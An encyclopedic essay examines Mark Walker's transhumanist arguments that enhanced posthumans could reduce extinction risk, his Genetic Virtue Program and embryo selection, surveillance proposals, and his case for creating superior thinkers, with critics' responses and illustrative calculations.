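# Mark Walker's argument that enhanced successors could prevent extinction

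## The argument that a future with only humans is the more dangerous one

Mark Walker (born 1963) is a Canadian-American philosopher who holds an endowed chair at New Mexico State University. He is on the board of directors of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to human enhancement, and was formerly on the board of Humanity+, an association of transhumanists. Walker uses "transhumanism" to mean the view that we can and should use technology to improve human biology. He thinks that enough of these changes would produce posthumans, beings descended from humans or made by them, with abilities so far beyond ours that they count as a new kind.

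Walker makes his argument about extinction in "Ship of Fools", an essay whose subtitle calls transhumanism the best bet to prevent the extinction of civilization. In June 2008 the online journal Metanexus ran a special issue on transhumanism that was, according to Metanexus' *Humans Plus or Minus*, uniformly critical. Transhumanists complained that the critics had misrepresented them, and in February 2009 they got an issue of their own. Walker's essay appeared in that second issue, though it is often misdated to 2008. It appeared again in the 2011 book "H±".

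### The alternatives Walker rules out

Critics of transhumanism object that creating posthumans is a reckless experiment, and Walker partly agrees. In his opening passage, which a blogger quoted at length in First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?*, he calls the project "a very dangerous social experiment" but says it is "even more dangerous not to attempt it", because technological advance makes it highly probable that a future with only humans ends in extinction. He deliberately leaves aside the more familiar case for posthumans, that smarter and better beings would be good to have. He defends his comparative claim by ruling out the other options.

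The danger he has in mind comes from dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve peaceful and destructive ends. His main example is biotechnology. Research meant to cure people can also help someone who wants to kill them, and more people gain that ability as knowledge spreads and equipment gets cheaper. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) had already warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threaten to make humans an endangered species.

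Joy proposed giving up dangerous technologies. Walker calls this relinquishment, and takes it to include giving up the knowledge and tools that already exist. *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux, 2009) quotes his argument that such a policy would have to "turn back the hands of time, technologically speaking". He compares it with Prohibition in the United States, which failed partly because the knowledge and rudimentary equipment for brewing were everywhere. A ban would also protect people only if every country adopted it, and countries with advanced genetics will not disarm without good assurance that the rest will do the same. Walker calls this "the usual disarmament impasse". Verdoux adds that a ban would drive the work underground, into the hands of hobbyists who already tinker with DNA at home. A writer in Communications of the ACM had made the same point about nanotechnology,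 arguing that outlawing it would leave all the expertise with the least responsible people.

The Prohibition comparison works well against a ban on all genetic engineering, since demand for its benefits is enormous. It works less well against a narrow ban, because very few people want a weapon that would kill them along with everyone else, whereas millions of Americans wanted to drink. The same ACM writer rejected sweeping relinquishment but thought that relinquishment "at the right level" belonged in any ethical response to these technologies. Walker argues by elimination, so his conclusion depends on his list of options being complete, and the list has no obvious place for this limited form of relinquishment.

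Walker next considers the steady-as-she-goes policy, which would allow continued world-engineering (developing technology for the world) but forbid person-engineering (using it to redesign people). He ascribes this policy to Francis Fukuyama, the political theorist who, Metanexus reports, called transhumanism "the most dangerous idea in the world". Fukuyama thinks that equal rights rest on an essence all humans share, and that redesigning people would damage it. Walker objects that Fukuyama "says nothing about how we are to address the dual-use problem". Under this policy, biology would keep advancing and unmodified people would keep gaining access to it.

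That is a good criticism of Fukuyama, but it also applies to Walker. Transhumanists want all the laboratories Fukuyama wants and more, so a society that enhances its members would still have dual-use biology. Whether enhancement makes extinction less likely therefore depends on what the posthumans are like and what they do.

Walker argues that posthumans could not do much more harm than we can, because humans have "almost hit the wall in our capacity for evil", a phrase highlighted by a critic in The New Atlantis. Once somebody can destroy civilization, extra ability adds little. He also argues that our fears about misuse amount to "fears about stupidity or viciousness", and that posthumans would have less of both. The astronomer Martin Rees makes a similar distinction between error and terror, and the essay *Error and Terror* raises the possibility that well-meaning people who make mistakes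 are the greater threat, in which case carefulness and intelligence would matter more to survival than kindness.

The division into stupidity and vice leaves out dangers like the disarmament impasse in Walker's own argument, in which no government need be stupid or wicked. Each one reasons sensibly from its own position, but together they maintain a danger that all of them would like to end. Brighter and better negotiators might find a way out. But the impasse comes from the situation as much as from the people in it, so Walker would need to explain why posthuman governments, or human and posthuman governments facing each other, would not end up in it too.

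### How many people would have to be safe

A small calculation, using illustrative figures that are not Walker's, shows how much the posthumans have to accomplish. Suppose that N people can each end civilization, and that each has probability p of doing so in any given year, by malice or by mistake, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does it is (1 − p)^N in one year and (1 − p)^(NT) over T years, which for small p is approximately exp(−NpT). Let p be one in a million and T a hundred years.

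| People who can each end civilization | Chance that civilization lasts a century |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

So far this supports Walker. Even though each person in the model is extremely unlikely to do anything terrible, civilization is almost certain to end once enough of them have the means.

If Walker's remedy turned half of the 100,000 into perfectly safe posthumans, the chance of survival would rise from 0.005% to 0.7%, a large proportional improvement that still leaves survival very unlikely. Getting back to 90% would require making about 99% of them safe. If the posthumans were added to the existing 100,000 instead of replacing some of them, even a million perfectly safe ones would not improve the chance of survival, because the original 100,000 would still be there.

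Real populations are less uniform than this. Perhaps a few hundred people pose most of the risk, in which case enhancing only them would be enough. But they are the least likely to volunteer to become more virtuous. The people who do volunteer are probably among the safest already, so enhancing half the population would remove less than half of the danger.

The posthumans can rescue the situation only by preventing catastrophes that other people would otherwise cause. If they could somehow stop 99 out of every 100, the survival chance would again be 90%, with nobody else enhanced. They might do this by governing, by policing, or by inventing defences. Walker says that the best candidates "to lead civilization through such perilous times" are the brightest and most virtuous, meaning posthumans. He leaves open how they would come to lead and how their leadership would affect a man with a dangerous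 laboratory in his garage. One reader who commented under the New Atlantis post complained that Walker never explains how posthumans would deflect the threat, beyond the thought that they might be wise and good. The argument badly needs answers to two questions the same reader asked: why the wisest and best people do not run the world now, and why they would be more likely to if somebody had manufactured them.

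Defence looks like the most promising of the three roles, because it requires no one to hand over power. Better scientists could produce better vaccines and detection, and unenhanced people would benefit without having to obey them. Verdoux has something like this in mind when asking who could handle the problems of the new technologies better than cognitively enhanced posthumans. If enhanced successors took this role, Walker's plan for greater intelligence would contribute more to survival than his Genetic Virtue Program, a proposal to find and spread genetic influences on virtuous behaviour. The intelligence plan would also have to compete with the ordinary scientists already working on defences.

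### What the critics object to

The New Atlantis critic begins by calling the essay close to a tautology: if the project produces smarter and more virtuous beings, then we will have smarter and more virtuous beings. This is a little unkind, because Walker says outright that the experiment is dangerous and so does not take success for granted. The more serious complaint is that comparing dangers requires estimating how likely each one is.

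How likely enhancement must be to succeed depends on how dangerous a human-only future is. Suppose that future offers the 0.005% chance of survival from the table. Then a project with a 1% chance of success, which gives a 90% chance of survival if it succeeds and kills everyone if it fails, still raises the overall chance of survival to 0.9%. That is 180 times higher, so the gamble is clearly worth taking. Now suppose a human-only future offers a 50% chance of survival, while enhancement offers 90% if it succeeds and 20% if it fails. Enhancement then needs at least a 43% chance of success to be the safer choice. Walker's conclusion is therefore much harder to support unless extinction is nearly certain in a human-only future.

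Verdoux collects some well-known guesses that bear on whether extinction is nearly certain. Rees put the chance that intelligent life fails to survive this century at 50%. Nick Bostrom, then an Oxford philosopher, put the chance of self-annihilation within a hundred years at no less than 25%, and the philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction within five hundred years at 30%. These guesses are about the future as a whole, not a future without enhancement, and Verdoux admits that gloomy authors may be likelier to write books on the subject. Still, they come from people who work on extinction risk, and they are much closer to 50% than to 0.005%. The commenter at the New Atlantis saw no sign that Walker had consulted experts about how serious his chosen danger is. Walker's argument depends mostly on a "high probability" of extinction, and that claim needs more support than this.

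The critic's next objection is that if posthumans differ from us as radically as some enthusiasts hope, their arrival might be just another way for human civilization to end. The blogger at First Things put it this way: "the only way to save humanity is to get rid of it ourselves." Whether this counts against Walker depends on what he wants to save. His title refers to the extinction of civilization, and a civilization might pass to successors of another kind. But a reader who cares about the survival of human beings, including herself and her grandchildren, needs an assurance that posthumans would keep unenhanced people alive and let them live decently, which the argument from extinction does not provide.

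The critic doubts that we would recognise posthuman goodness, and gives the example of a cat that is fed less than it wants and has no idea that its owner is acting for its benefit. This difficulty is smaller at the start of Walker's programme than at the end. The Genetic Virtue Program begins from behaviour that people already call virtuous, so its early results should look like ordinary decency, only more common. But ordinary decent people are not posthumans, and our present judgement becomes a less useful check as the project moves towards a new kind of being. Walker wants his leaders to come from the late stages, where that check is weakest.

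Walker's remaining assumption is that nothing could be worse than the end of civilization. The critic thinks some things are worse, and suspects that Walker lacks imagination here, since neuroscience may create new ways to inflict pain and degradation, and some transhumanists hope to remake nature as a whole. A reader might fairly reply that this objection should not rest too much on speculation about torture machines.

 

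However, the ceiling limits only how bad a catastrophe can be, not how likely one is. In the calculation above, p covers both the chance that somebody attempts to cause a catastrophe or makes a serious mistake and the chance that a catastrophe results. A cleverer attacker gets past more defences and succeeds more often. Unless posthumans are also more virtuous and careful than humans, they could raise the probability of a disaster that humans were already able to cause.

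### A pessimist's defence, and what its author came to think

Verdoux defends Walker's conclusion but concedes nearly everything that worries its critics. The argument is that transhumanism would make us more likely to annihilate ourselves, but the alternatives would almost certainly increase that likelihood more. Anyone who wants to keep the increase small should therefore choose transhumanism, "the safest unsafe passage into the future". Verdoux calls this position rational capitulationism and presents it as a refinement of Walker's argument that does not rely on the usual faith in progress.

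Verdoux supports the claim that danger is rising with Bostrom's list of 23 categories of existential risk, compared with one or two before 1945. This is weak evidence, because the number depends on how finely one divides the categories, and several of the 23 are labelled "something unforeseen". Verdoux also cites a series of probabilities that starts with the negligible chance of an asteroid or comet impact, goes on to President Kennedy's estimate of a 33 to 50 per cent chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and ends with Rees's 50 per cent for the whole century. These figures concern different events over different periods, so they do not form the upward trend that Verdoux sees in them.

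The second premise has a worse problem. One of the alternatives is anarcho-primitivism, a return to the life of hunter-gatherers. Verdoux rejects it because the transition would cause suffering on a scale "too morally repugnant" to contemplate. Most people will agree, but the premise was about the risk of extinction, not suffering. At most, Verdoux has shown that transhumanism is the safest of the options a decent person could accept.

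Verdoux was an earlier pen name of Émile Torres, now among the best-known critics of transhumanism. Torres summarised the same argument in *Rational Capitulationism* (2009), published that December under the name Phil Torres, and called the journal article "my recent paper". Even then, Torres's endorsement was tentative. Torres thought the outcome might be undesirable, but supported transhumanism because a blanket moratorium on person-engineering seemed "entirely implausible".

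Torres later explained that reasoning to R.U. Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*. The technologies had seemed inevitable to Torres, so trying to stop them was pointless, and the best course was to join the transhumanists and help the project go well. This inference is shaky. People with enough influence to steer a technology may also have enough to slow it, and anyone who accepts only the first possibility needs to explain why. Torres has since favoured a moratorium on AI development, which is a form of the relinquishment that Verdoux had dismissed.

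Torres now objects to what "extinction" has come to mean. Torres told Sirius that Bostrom's original notion of existential risk included the creation of a posthuman civilization, so that lost potential came to matter more than the deaths of people now alive. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori Center's Émile Torres warns about tech billionaires' ideologies* (2025), Torres warned that visions of a posthuman utopia risk environmental harm, societal disruption and policy capture. These objections don't refute the 2009 argument step by step, but they again raise the question the First Things blogger had asked in jest, whether a plan to prevent extinction has succeeded if it ends with our replacement.

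### Surveillance as another way out

Walker later explored a different answer to the same danger. In *Human Extinction and Farsighted Universal Surveillance*, Walker (2012) considers spreading microscopic sensors everywhere to guard against the threat that genetic engineering and nanotechnology pose to human life. He accepts that such a system would erode privacy on a scale nobody has yet imagined. Since much of what people do in private has no bearing on security, he proposes masking, in which technology might hide those details in the data while leaving dangerous activity visible. Walker conjectures that masking would even improve security, because the public would be more willing to accept the sensors. A later version, *Privacy vs. Security* (Walker, 2017), adds recommendations for bodies such as the National Security Agency.

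It is unclear whether software could do the masking reliably. A system has to examine an activity in some way before it can classify it as harmless, and whoever controls the classification has a great deal of power. But if the masking works, sensors that let the authorities stop 99% of catastrophes would do for the 100,000 what the posthumans were supposed to do, without changing anybody's genes.

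This makes the sensors a rival to enhancement, which is awkward for the argument in "Ship of Fools". Prohibition failed because nobody could watch every cellar, but universal surveillance would cover them all, making both relinquishment and steady-as-she-goes much easier to enforce than Walker assumed in 2009. International enforcement would still be difficult, since a country that stayed outside the system would not be monitored. When Bostrom later made his own case for mass surveillance, he paired it with a more effective global government, according to Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*.

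The sensors could also serve as temporary protection. Genetically enhanced children take about twenty years to grow up. With 100,000 dangerous people and the same one-in-a-million risk, the chance of surviving those twenty years is about 14%, even if the new adults remove the danger as soon as they come of age. Walker's plan therefore needs some other protection in the meantime, and surveillance might provide it. Posthumans might then take over the surveillance, if they really were less prone to stupidity and vice than the officials they replaced. But a system that can protect unenhanced people for twenty years might protect them for a hundred, and then Walker would have to argue for posthumans from the benefits he had set aside.

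## The proposal to make virtue more common by genetic means

The Genetic Virtue Program is Walker's plan for producing the kind of virtuous successors his extinction argument depends on, although he first proposed it for a different reason. In *Genetic Virtue*, Walker (2003) starts from a news report about some ninety teenagers who fought with bats and knives in a prosperous part of Canada. One died and three were in critical condition. Poverty could not explain the fight, and Walker notes that such cruelty occurs in every known society. He concludes that some evil comes from human nature, in which case education alone will never remove all of it.

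He restated the proposal in *Enhancing genetic virtue*, a journal article of September 2009 that cites "Ship of Fools". The same journal, Politics and the Life Sciences (2010), ran a forum on it the following March. (The article and the forum went online in 2016, so catalogues often give that date.)

### From virtues to embryos

Philosophers would first choose the virtues and describe how people who have them behave. Walker chooses truthfulness, justice and caring for others. Psychologists would then treat each virtue as a personality trait, a pattern of behaviour that stays fairly stable over time and across situations. They would measure how much of each trait people have and look for its components. Caring, for example, might turn out to be two traits, one directed at family and friends and the other at strangers.

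Studies of twins and adopted children would show how far differences in these traits are associated with genetic differences. Geneticists would look for the genes involved. Prospective parents could use the findings to choose among embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which clinics could already screen in 2003, or eventually to have an embryo's genes altered.

Walker wants to make children "better equipped to learn how to be virtuous". He does not expect them to be good from birth, and he accepts that a child with helpful genes would probably still turn out badly in a Nazi youth camp.

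### How far the empirical premise reaches

The programme can work only if virtues are real traits of character, at least some are partly heritable, and scientists can find and control the genes responsible.

Some social psychologists doubt that character explains much of people's behaviour, because situations seem to explain it better. They often cite Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks for wrong answers on a test. In one round all forty went up to 300 volts, and 26 continued to the maximum of 450. Walker replies that the result may reveal a trait most people share, such as obedience to authority, and that character and situation can both matter. That seems right, but a review of personality research he mentions in a note put the average correlation between character and behaviour at 0.3. At that level, character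 would account for only about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in what people do on a given occasion.

Walker reports that genetic differences often explain 30 to 50% of the differences in personality traits, but he calls the evidence for the heritability of virtues "somewhat circumstantial". The evidence is strongest for caring, which overlaps with agreeableness, one of the five broad traits that personality psychologists measure. Twin studies find that agreeableness is moderately heritable. For truthfulness, Walker relies on antisocial personality disorder, which is partly heritable and has lying as one of its diagnostic criteria. He notes that this does not show that honesty is heritable in people without the disorder.

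Walker's argument about justice contains a mistake. He cites evidence that children everywhere go through similar stages in their reasoning about fairness. He also cites an experiment by Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, in which people solved a logical puzzle about 25% of the time in its ordinary form and about 75% when it concerned a social contract. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that humans evolved a special ability to detect cheats. Even if they are right, an ability that everybody has may come from our genes and still have a heritability close to zero, because heritability measures differences between people. Having five fingers is the standard example. Embryo selection works only on differences, so the more universal the sense of justice is, the less the programme can do to improve it.

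Even a high heritability does not show which genes matter or whether anyone can use them. In 2003 Walker was encouraged by two studies that linked sensation seeking to DRD4, a gene for a dopamine receptor. His critics in the forum discussed this kind of evidence at length.

### How far the moral premise reaches

Walker assumes that it is permissible to enhance people in other ways, for instance by strengthening their immune systems, and that we should teach children to be virtuous. He then argues that there is no good objection to genetic means in particular. In what he calls a "companions in innocence" argument, he claims that any objection to the programme has a counterpart that applies to moral education, which nobody thinks we should give up.

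One objection is that people with engineered characters would not choose their virtues freely. Walker imagines Abdul, who is virtuous by the strictest standard, choosing good acts knowingly and for their own sake. If Abdul's genes did not prevent him from being virtuous, the same genes cannot prevent his clone from being virtuous. Another objection is that virtue acquired with genetic help would deserve less praise. Walker answers with the example of twins, Jill and Lil, who become equally virtuous although Jill grew up among vicious people and Lil had an excellent moral education. Jill may deserve more credit, but that is no reason to stop educating children like Lil.

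These replies are convincing as far as they go, but the comparison is weaker when it comes to correcting mistakes. Parents who teach a child something foolish can stop when they see the results, and the child can argue with them. Parents cannot undo their choice of embryo, and the child may pass the chosen genes on. Walker suggests that an injection might one day switch off engineered genes, but embryo selection doesn't provide a way to do this.

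If the moral premise is sound, the programme is permissible. The 2009 abstract uses the stronger term "moral necessity", which would require evidence that the programme does enough good to justify its cost. Walker conceded in 2003 that if the programme were very expensive, the money might be better spent on upbringing.

### The forum of 2010

Six writers responded to the article, and Walker found most of them unsympathetic. In his rejoinder, *In defense of the Genetic Virtue Program*, he said he was surprised that they wrote so little about the program's main aim, reducing evil.

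The historian Jamie Bronstein, in *Objecting to the Genetic Virtue Program*, says Walker may have identified the central ethical malady of the century, and compares his aim with the campaigns against polio and smallpox. But she thinks history gives more hope for moral improvement through socialization than he allows. Walker replies that he never denied such hope and has himself recommended better socialization. This doesn't fully answer her, because she had said that he thought further progress too improbable, not that he ruled it out. His 2003 paper also ends by calling the programme "the only hope on the horizon" for escaping history's slaughter. Bronstein's subtitle also mentions tradeoffs, and Walker's concession about cost supports her on this point, since schools and families can start improving socialization now.

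Athena Andreadis, a biologist at the University of Massachusetts Medical School, attacked the genetics in *The tempting illusion of genetic virtue*. She complains that Walker lists caveats while implying that he doubts them. Walker does this in the 2003 paper when he considers the possibility that virtues are heritable but that nobody can find or control the genes, and says he mentions it "only in the interest of completeness". Andreadis also cites an article on epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on which others are present. Epistasis is a problem for copying virtue from exemplary people, because reproduction breaks up the gene combinations that may have made them exemplary. Walker had acknowledged in 2003 that many interacting genes would be involved, but thought that early successes showed the problem "may not be insurmountable".

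The political scientist Larry Arnhart examined those successes in *Can Virtue be Genetically Engineered?* (2010), a post on the blog Darwinian Conservatism with the same title as his forum piece. He finds only two possible examples of specific genetic links to character in Walker's 2009 article. One is DRD4, but a 2002 review had found its connection with novelty seeking to be small. The other is antisocial personality disorder, where the studies Walker cites report some heritability but identify no genes. Arnhart adds that Gregory Stock, whose book *Redesigning Humans* Walker relies on for the technology, admits that our biology may be too complex to rework.

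Later research has mostly supported Arnhart and Andreadis. In *Challenging the utility of polygenic scores for social science*, Burt calls the years of searching for individual genes that interact with the environment to shape behaviour "by and large, a spectacular failure". Geneticists now add up the tiny effects of very many variants into a polygenic score. This method is much better, but it is a less powerful tool for Walker's programme than a handful of virtue genes would have been.

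Arnhart also asks who would set the standards of virtue. Letting governments do it risks tyranny. Walker prefers to leave the choice to parents. According to Darwinian Conservatism, he says that parents who later changed their minds could send their truthful, caring children to "remedial camps" to unlearn these traits. Arnhart briefly takes this for moral relativism, then withdraws the charge because Walker clearly thinks some things are evil. Walker's remark about the camps is better read as a claim that genes do not determine character. But if a camp can undo the genetic programme's effects, upbringing must be the stronger influence, which is close to Bronstein's argument.

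Walker's one clear ally was the philosopher Russell Blackford. In *Genetically engineered people*, Blackford agrees that there is no moral difference between genetic and environmental ways of making virtue more likely, and he defends this view against the charge that the genetic way takes away a child's autonomy. This supports Walker's moral premise but does not answer the objections of Andreadis and Arnhart. The remaining contributors were R. H. Sprinkle and the philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose book *Liberal Eugenics* Walker had cited.

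### What choosing an embryo would achieve

Parents can now buy something like the selection Walker described. Live Science (2026) names four companies that offer to rank embryos by polygenic scores: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* describes Nucleus's claims of "genetic optimization" as fantasy built on a reliable older technology. *The elusive associations of nucleotides with human success* (2025), a review of genetics in education and social policy, stresses that a DNA sequence alone cannot determine precisely which traits a person will have. That uncertainty need not rule out a programme to make virtue more common if the average improvement were large enough.

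The average improvement is easy to estimate. Suppose a score predicts a share R² of the variation in a trait. Across the population, the predicted values have a standard deviation of √R², in units of the trait's own standard deviation. Embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do: about half of the genetic variation lies within families, so their predicted values have a standard deviation of √(R²/2). The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos is therefore

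E(max of n) × √(R²/2)

where E(max of n) is the average height of the best of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For ten embryos it is 1.54. If R² is 1%, the gain is 1.54 × 0.071, or about 0.11 standard deviations, which would move an average child from the 50th percentile to the 54th.

The 1% is illustrative. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* says that scores often predict a few percent of the variance in a trait. It also warns that some early scores reflected the advantages of well-off families as well as genes, so developers need to test scores on siblings. The table shows how the gain changes with better scores and more embryos.

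| Share of variation the score predicts | Gain from the best of 10 embryos | Gain from the best of 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 SD | 0.23 SD |
| 5% | 0.24 SD | 0.51 SD |
| 40% | 0.69 SD | 1.45 SD |

The bottom row assumes a score that captures all the heritability, with heritability set at the middle of Walker's range. Nobody is close to having such a score for any virtue. The right-hand column assumes that clinics can make eggs from ordinary body cells. Even then, a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain.

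Better scores for virtue would also need better measurements of virtue. Many personality studies use questionnaires, and a dishonest person may well claim to be honest. Walker imagines testing 100 people for truthfulness, finding 60 who behave truthfully, and then removing 15 who take no pleasure in it, don't know what they are doing or tell the truth compulsively, which leaves 45. This method is sensible for a small group, but geneticists typically need samples in the hundreds of thousands to build a good score, and it is hard to see how anyone could examine so many people so carefully.

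The figure of 0.11 understates what selection might do at the extremes, where the people Walker fears are likely to be, because a small shift in the average has a larger proportional effect there. Suppose the dangerous people are the worst 1 in 10,000 on some bell-shaped trait. If all parents chose the best of ten embryos with a 1% score, the number of such people in the new generation would fall by a little over a third. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes a similar contrast in medicine, where selection has limited use for continuous traits but choosing the lowest-risk embryo might cut the relative risk of some diseases by close to half.

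In the earlier model, where 100,000 people can each end civilization, removing a third of them raises the chance of surviving a century from 0.005% to about 0.2%. This estimate is generous to the programme because it assumes that the trait alone determines who is dangerous. If the trait's correlation with dangerous behaviour is only 0.3, the number of dangerous people falls by about 12% rather than a third.

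It also assumes that every parent takes part. Scientific American quotes Nucleus's founder as saying that one in 50 people in the United States is conceived through IVF. If all IVF parents selected for virtue and nobody else did, the number of dangerous people would fall by less than 1%, and the survival chance would still round to 0.005%. Children from embryos chosen today will not be adults until the late 2040s.

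With the 40% score and universal participation, however, the number of dangerous people would fall by 95% or more, and once the new generation had replaced the old, the chance of surviving a century would be better than even. So Walker is right that genetic selection could in principle make civilization much safer. But it would require a near-complete understanding of the genetics of character and the cooperation of almost every parent, and a programme meant to avert catastrophe within decades cannot count on either.

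### Virtues that do harm in other settings

Walker's own discussion of Milgram gives a reason to doubt the calculation's assumption that more of a virtue is always safer. He notes that obedience to authority is useful when people pay their taxes or pull over for ambulances, but it may also have led Milgram's volunteers to keep giving shocks. A programme that made people more obedient would reduce the number of lone attackers, but it would also give a government weapons laboratory more willing staff.

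The virtues on Walker's list have problems similar to those of obedience, which he doesn't include. He asks whether a truthful person should tell the Nazis at the door about the fugitives in the house, and leaves the answer to ethical theory. The effect of caring depends heavily on who receives the care. He allows that care for family and friends might be heritable while care for humanity in general is not. In that case, selection would strengthen the attachments for which people go to war without making them care more about strangers. Agreeableness, his best-supported trait, includes being trusting, which is undesirable in someone who controls access to a laboratory full of pathogens.

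Walker admires Gandhi's pacifism and counts war as an evil, so in Darwinian Conservatism Arnhart asks whether the programme would remove the disposition to fight, and whether parents who valued military courage could select for it. Walker answers that pacifists can be courageous too, because they resist evil without violence. An anonymous reader of the post raises a difficulty similar to the impasse over disarmament. If most countries made their people nonviolent, the last one to do so would be strongly tempted to stay as it was and keep the advantage.

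Another reader, Troy Camplin, offered a hypothetical example in which courage requires two different variants of a gene, while two copies of one variant make people rash and two copies of the other make them cowardly. Two courageous parents would then have, on average, one rash child and one cowardly child in every four. Clinics could select embryos with both variants, but they would have to do so in every generation because the trait would never breed true.

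A score for a single trait is therefore a poor guide to how someone will behave in the rare situations that matter most for extinction, which researchers have the fewest chances to study. This does not show that kindness and honesty are dangerous. Most people would rather live among kind and honest neighbours, and would probably be safer for it.

### Virtue before intelligence

Walker (2018) returns to the programme in *Genetic Engineering, Virtue-First Enhancement, and Deification in Neo-Irenaean Theodicy*, linking it to the Christian idea that life in an imperfect world builds souls. He argues that planning for "virtue-first enhancement" is of paramount importance. Like the earlier arguments, this one concerns altered human beings and does not extend to artificial successors.

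A reply in the same journal, *Genetically Engineered Traits versus Virtuous Living* (2018), objects that inborn traits are not a virtuous character, which people can acquire only through self-discipline. Colgrove, McAllister and Rea, in *Moral Enhancement, Acquired Virtue, and Theism*, also argue that virtue has to be acquired. Both papers may be right about what virtue is, but the distinction matters little for survival, since a person born too gentle to ever release a pathogen poses no more danger than one who became that gentle through years of effort.

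Putting virtue first makes sense if other enhancements are coming anyway. In 2003 Walker compared three futures: one without genetic enhancement, one that enhances only intelligence or some other non-moral trait, and one that enhances virtue as well. He argued that if a ban is unenforceable, even someone who would prefer no enhancement should prefer the future that includes virtue to the one that leaves it out. This is a better argument for the programme than the hope of ending evil, because enhancing virtue would need to bring only a modest benefit. It also fits the earlier worry that a cleverer attacker succeeds more often.

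A problem with the proposal is that it leaves the choice to parents. A child's intelligence benefits the child and the family, but if a child will never misuse a laboratory, most of the benefit goes to strangers. Parents who can rank their embryos on only one trait therefore have a reason to choose intelligence and rely on other parents to choose virtue. The 2018 reply warns against a free market in gene modification as an expression of social sin, but ordinary parental love would be enough to make parents put intelligence first.

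## The proposal to create better thinkers, and whether the person survives

Walker's plan for more intelligent beings began as a plan for better philosophers. The idea dates back at least to his doctoral thesis, *Becoming Gods* (Walker, 1994), and he argued for it in 2002 in *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*. Philosophers from Plato to Hegel hoped to reach a complete and final account of reality. That hope was easier to hold when people believed that the human mind was partly divine. If natural selection produced our minds, we have no particular reason to expect them to be capable of reaching such an account. Walker quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who remarks that nobody would be impressed by a proof that spiders must be able to understand the true science.

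Philosophy may aim at more than philosophers can achieve. Donald Davidson's work implies that it does not. Pragmatists such as Richard Rorty want to set philosophy easier aims. Thomas Nagel thinks philosophers should keep trying, although they will mostly fail. Walker adds a fourth response, which he calls inflationism: we could try to create thinkers who exceed us in intelligence by as much as we exceed apes. His slogan is that "philosophy ought to abandon us". Walker argues that the usual reason for giving up on the old questions, that nobody can answer them, is true at most of humans. People who give up on them could still object that creating such beings would be wrong, and he does not answer that objection in 2002.

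The main obstacle is Davidson's argument that any two languages can be translated into each other, which seems to rule out thoughts wholly beyond our reach. Walker points out that Davidson sets aside the case where translation works in only one direction. An adult can express everything a five-year-old says, but the child cannot express everything the adult says, and the same might be true of a superior being and us. Walker adds that vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, which convey information but don't amount to a language. Something might be as far above language as language is above those calls. Walker is right that Davidson's argument is incomplete, which is all he claims.

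It is less clear that philosophy needs more intelligence. Walker imagines a true theory of the universe with so many initial conditions that no human could hold it in mind, and a better brain would help with that. But some philosophical disputes may last because people care about different things, or because the question has no answer. Intelligence would help less with those, which include many of the disputes that matter to a government. Walker's use of one-way translation against Davidson also creates a problem for his own later claim that the brightest and most virtuous should lead, since people would have to follow leaders whose reasons no human language could express.

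In 2002 Walker already doubted that anyone could enforce a worldwide ban, because genetic research needs much less industry than nuclear weapons do. But he listed human extinction among the dangers of going ahead, asking, "What if our transcendent children turn on us?" "Ship of Fools" added the danger from unenhanced people with access to the same science, which made extinction an argument for his proposal.

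### Disbelieving one's own philosophy

Walker later became more pessimistic about human philosophers. In *Outlines of Skeptical-Dogmatism* (2023), he argues that we should disbelieve our philosophical views, whereas the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics only suspended judgement about theirs. On political morality, for example, he thinks we should disbelieve libertarianism, conservatism, socialism, liberalism and any other ideology. In 2025 the *International Journal for the Study of Skepticism* published his summary of the book and his "Replies to Critics".

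One of his arguments concerns accuracy. Walker (2022), in *Na-Na, Na-Na, Boo-Boo*, considers disputes among three or more incompatible positions. Suppose, to take a simple case, that there are five positions and exactly one is true. Somebody who disbelieves all five is right about four of them. Somebody who believes one and disbelieves the rest is right about all five after a correct choice, and about three after a wrong one. If the probability of choosing correctly is p, the expected number of correct judgements is

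5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p

which is more than 4 only when p is above one half. If philosophers divide evenly among the five positions, only a fifth of them can be right, so few of them can reasonably claim a p that high.

The claim that we ought to create posthumans seems to fall under this rule. In "Ship of Fools" it has two main rivals, relinquishment and steady-as-she-goes, and the three positions are incompatible. Unless Walker has a special reason to think he is more reliable than his opponents, he should conclude that his transhumanism is probably false.

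Walker could reply that a policy can be the best choice even if it is probably not the safest. If transhumanism had a 40% chance of being the safest policy and two rivals had 30% each, it would still be the likeliest winner, and Walker calls it the "best bet" in his subtitle. Some of his case is also empirical, such as the claim that cheap biotechnology could kill everyone, and scepticism about philosophy does not undermine that part. But someone with a 60% chance of having picked the wrong policy should want steps that can be reversed, and creating a new kind of being is not obviously reversible. Walker's scepticism makes his confidence in the experiment hard to justify, though it doesn't rule the experiment out.

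### Two experiments on the brain

In 2002 Walker expected the better philosophers to have bigger brains. A human brain is about 1,300 cubic centimetres, and he estimated that an ape of our size would have a brain of about 400. He hypothesised that a primate with a brain of 2,200 cubic centimetres would exceed us in intelligence as we exceed chimpanzees, and named it *Homo bigheadus*. He admitted that it might need a stronger heart, that the organisation of the brain may matter more than its size, and that dolphins fit the pattern badly.

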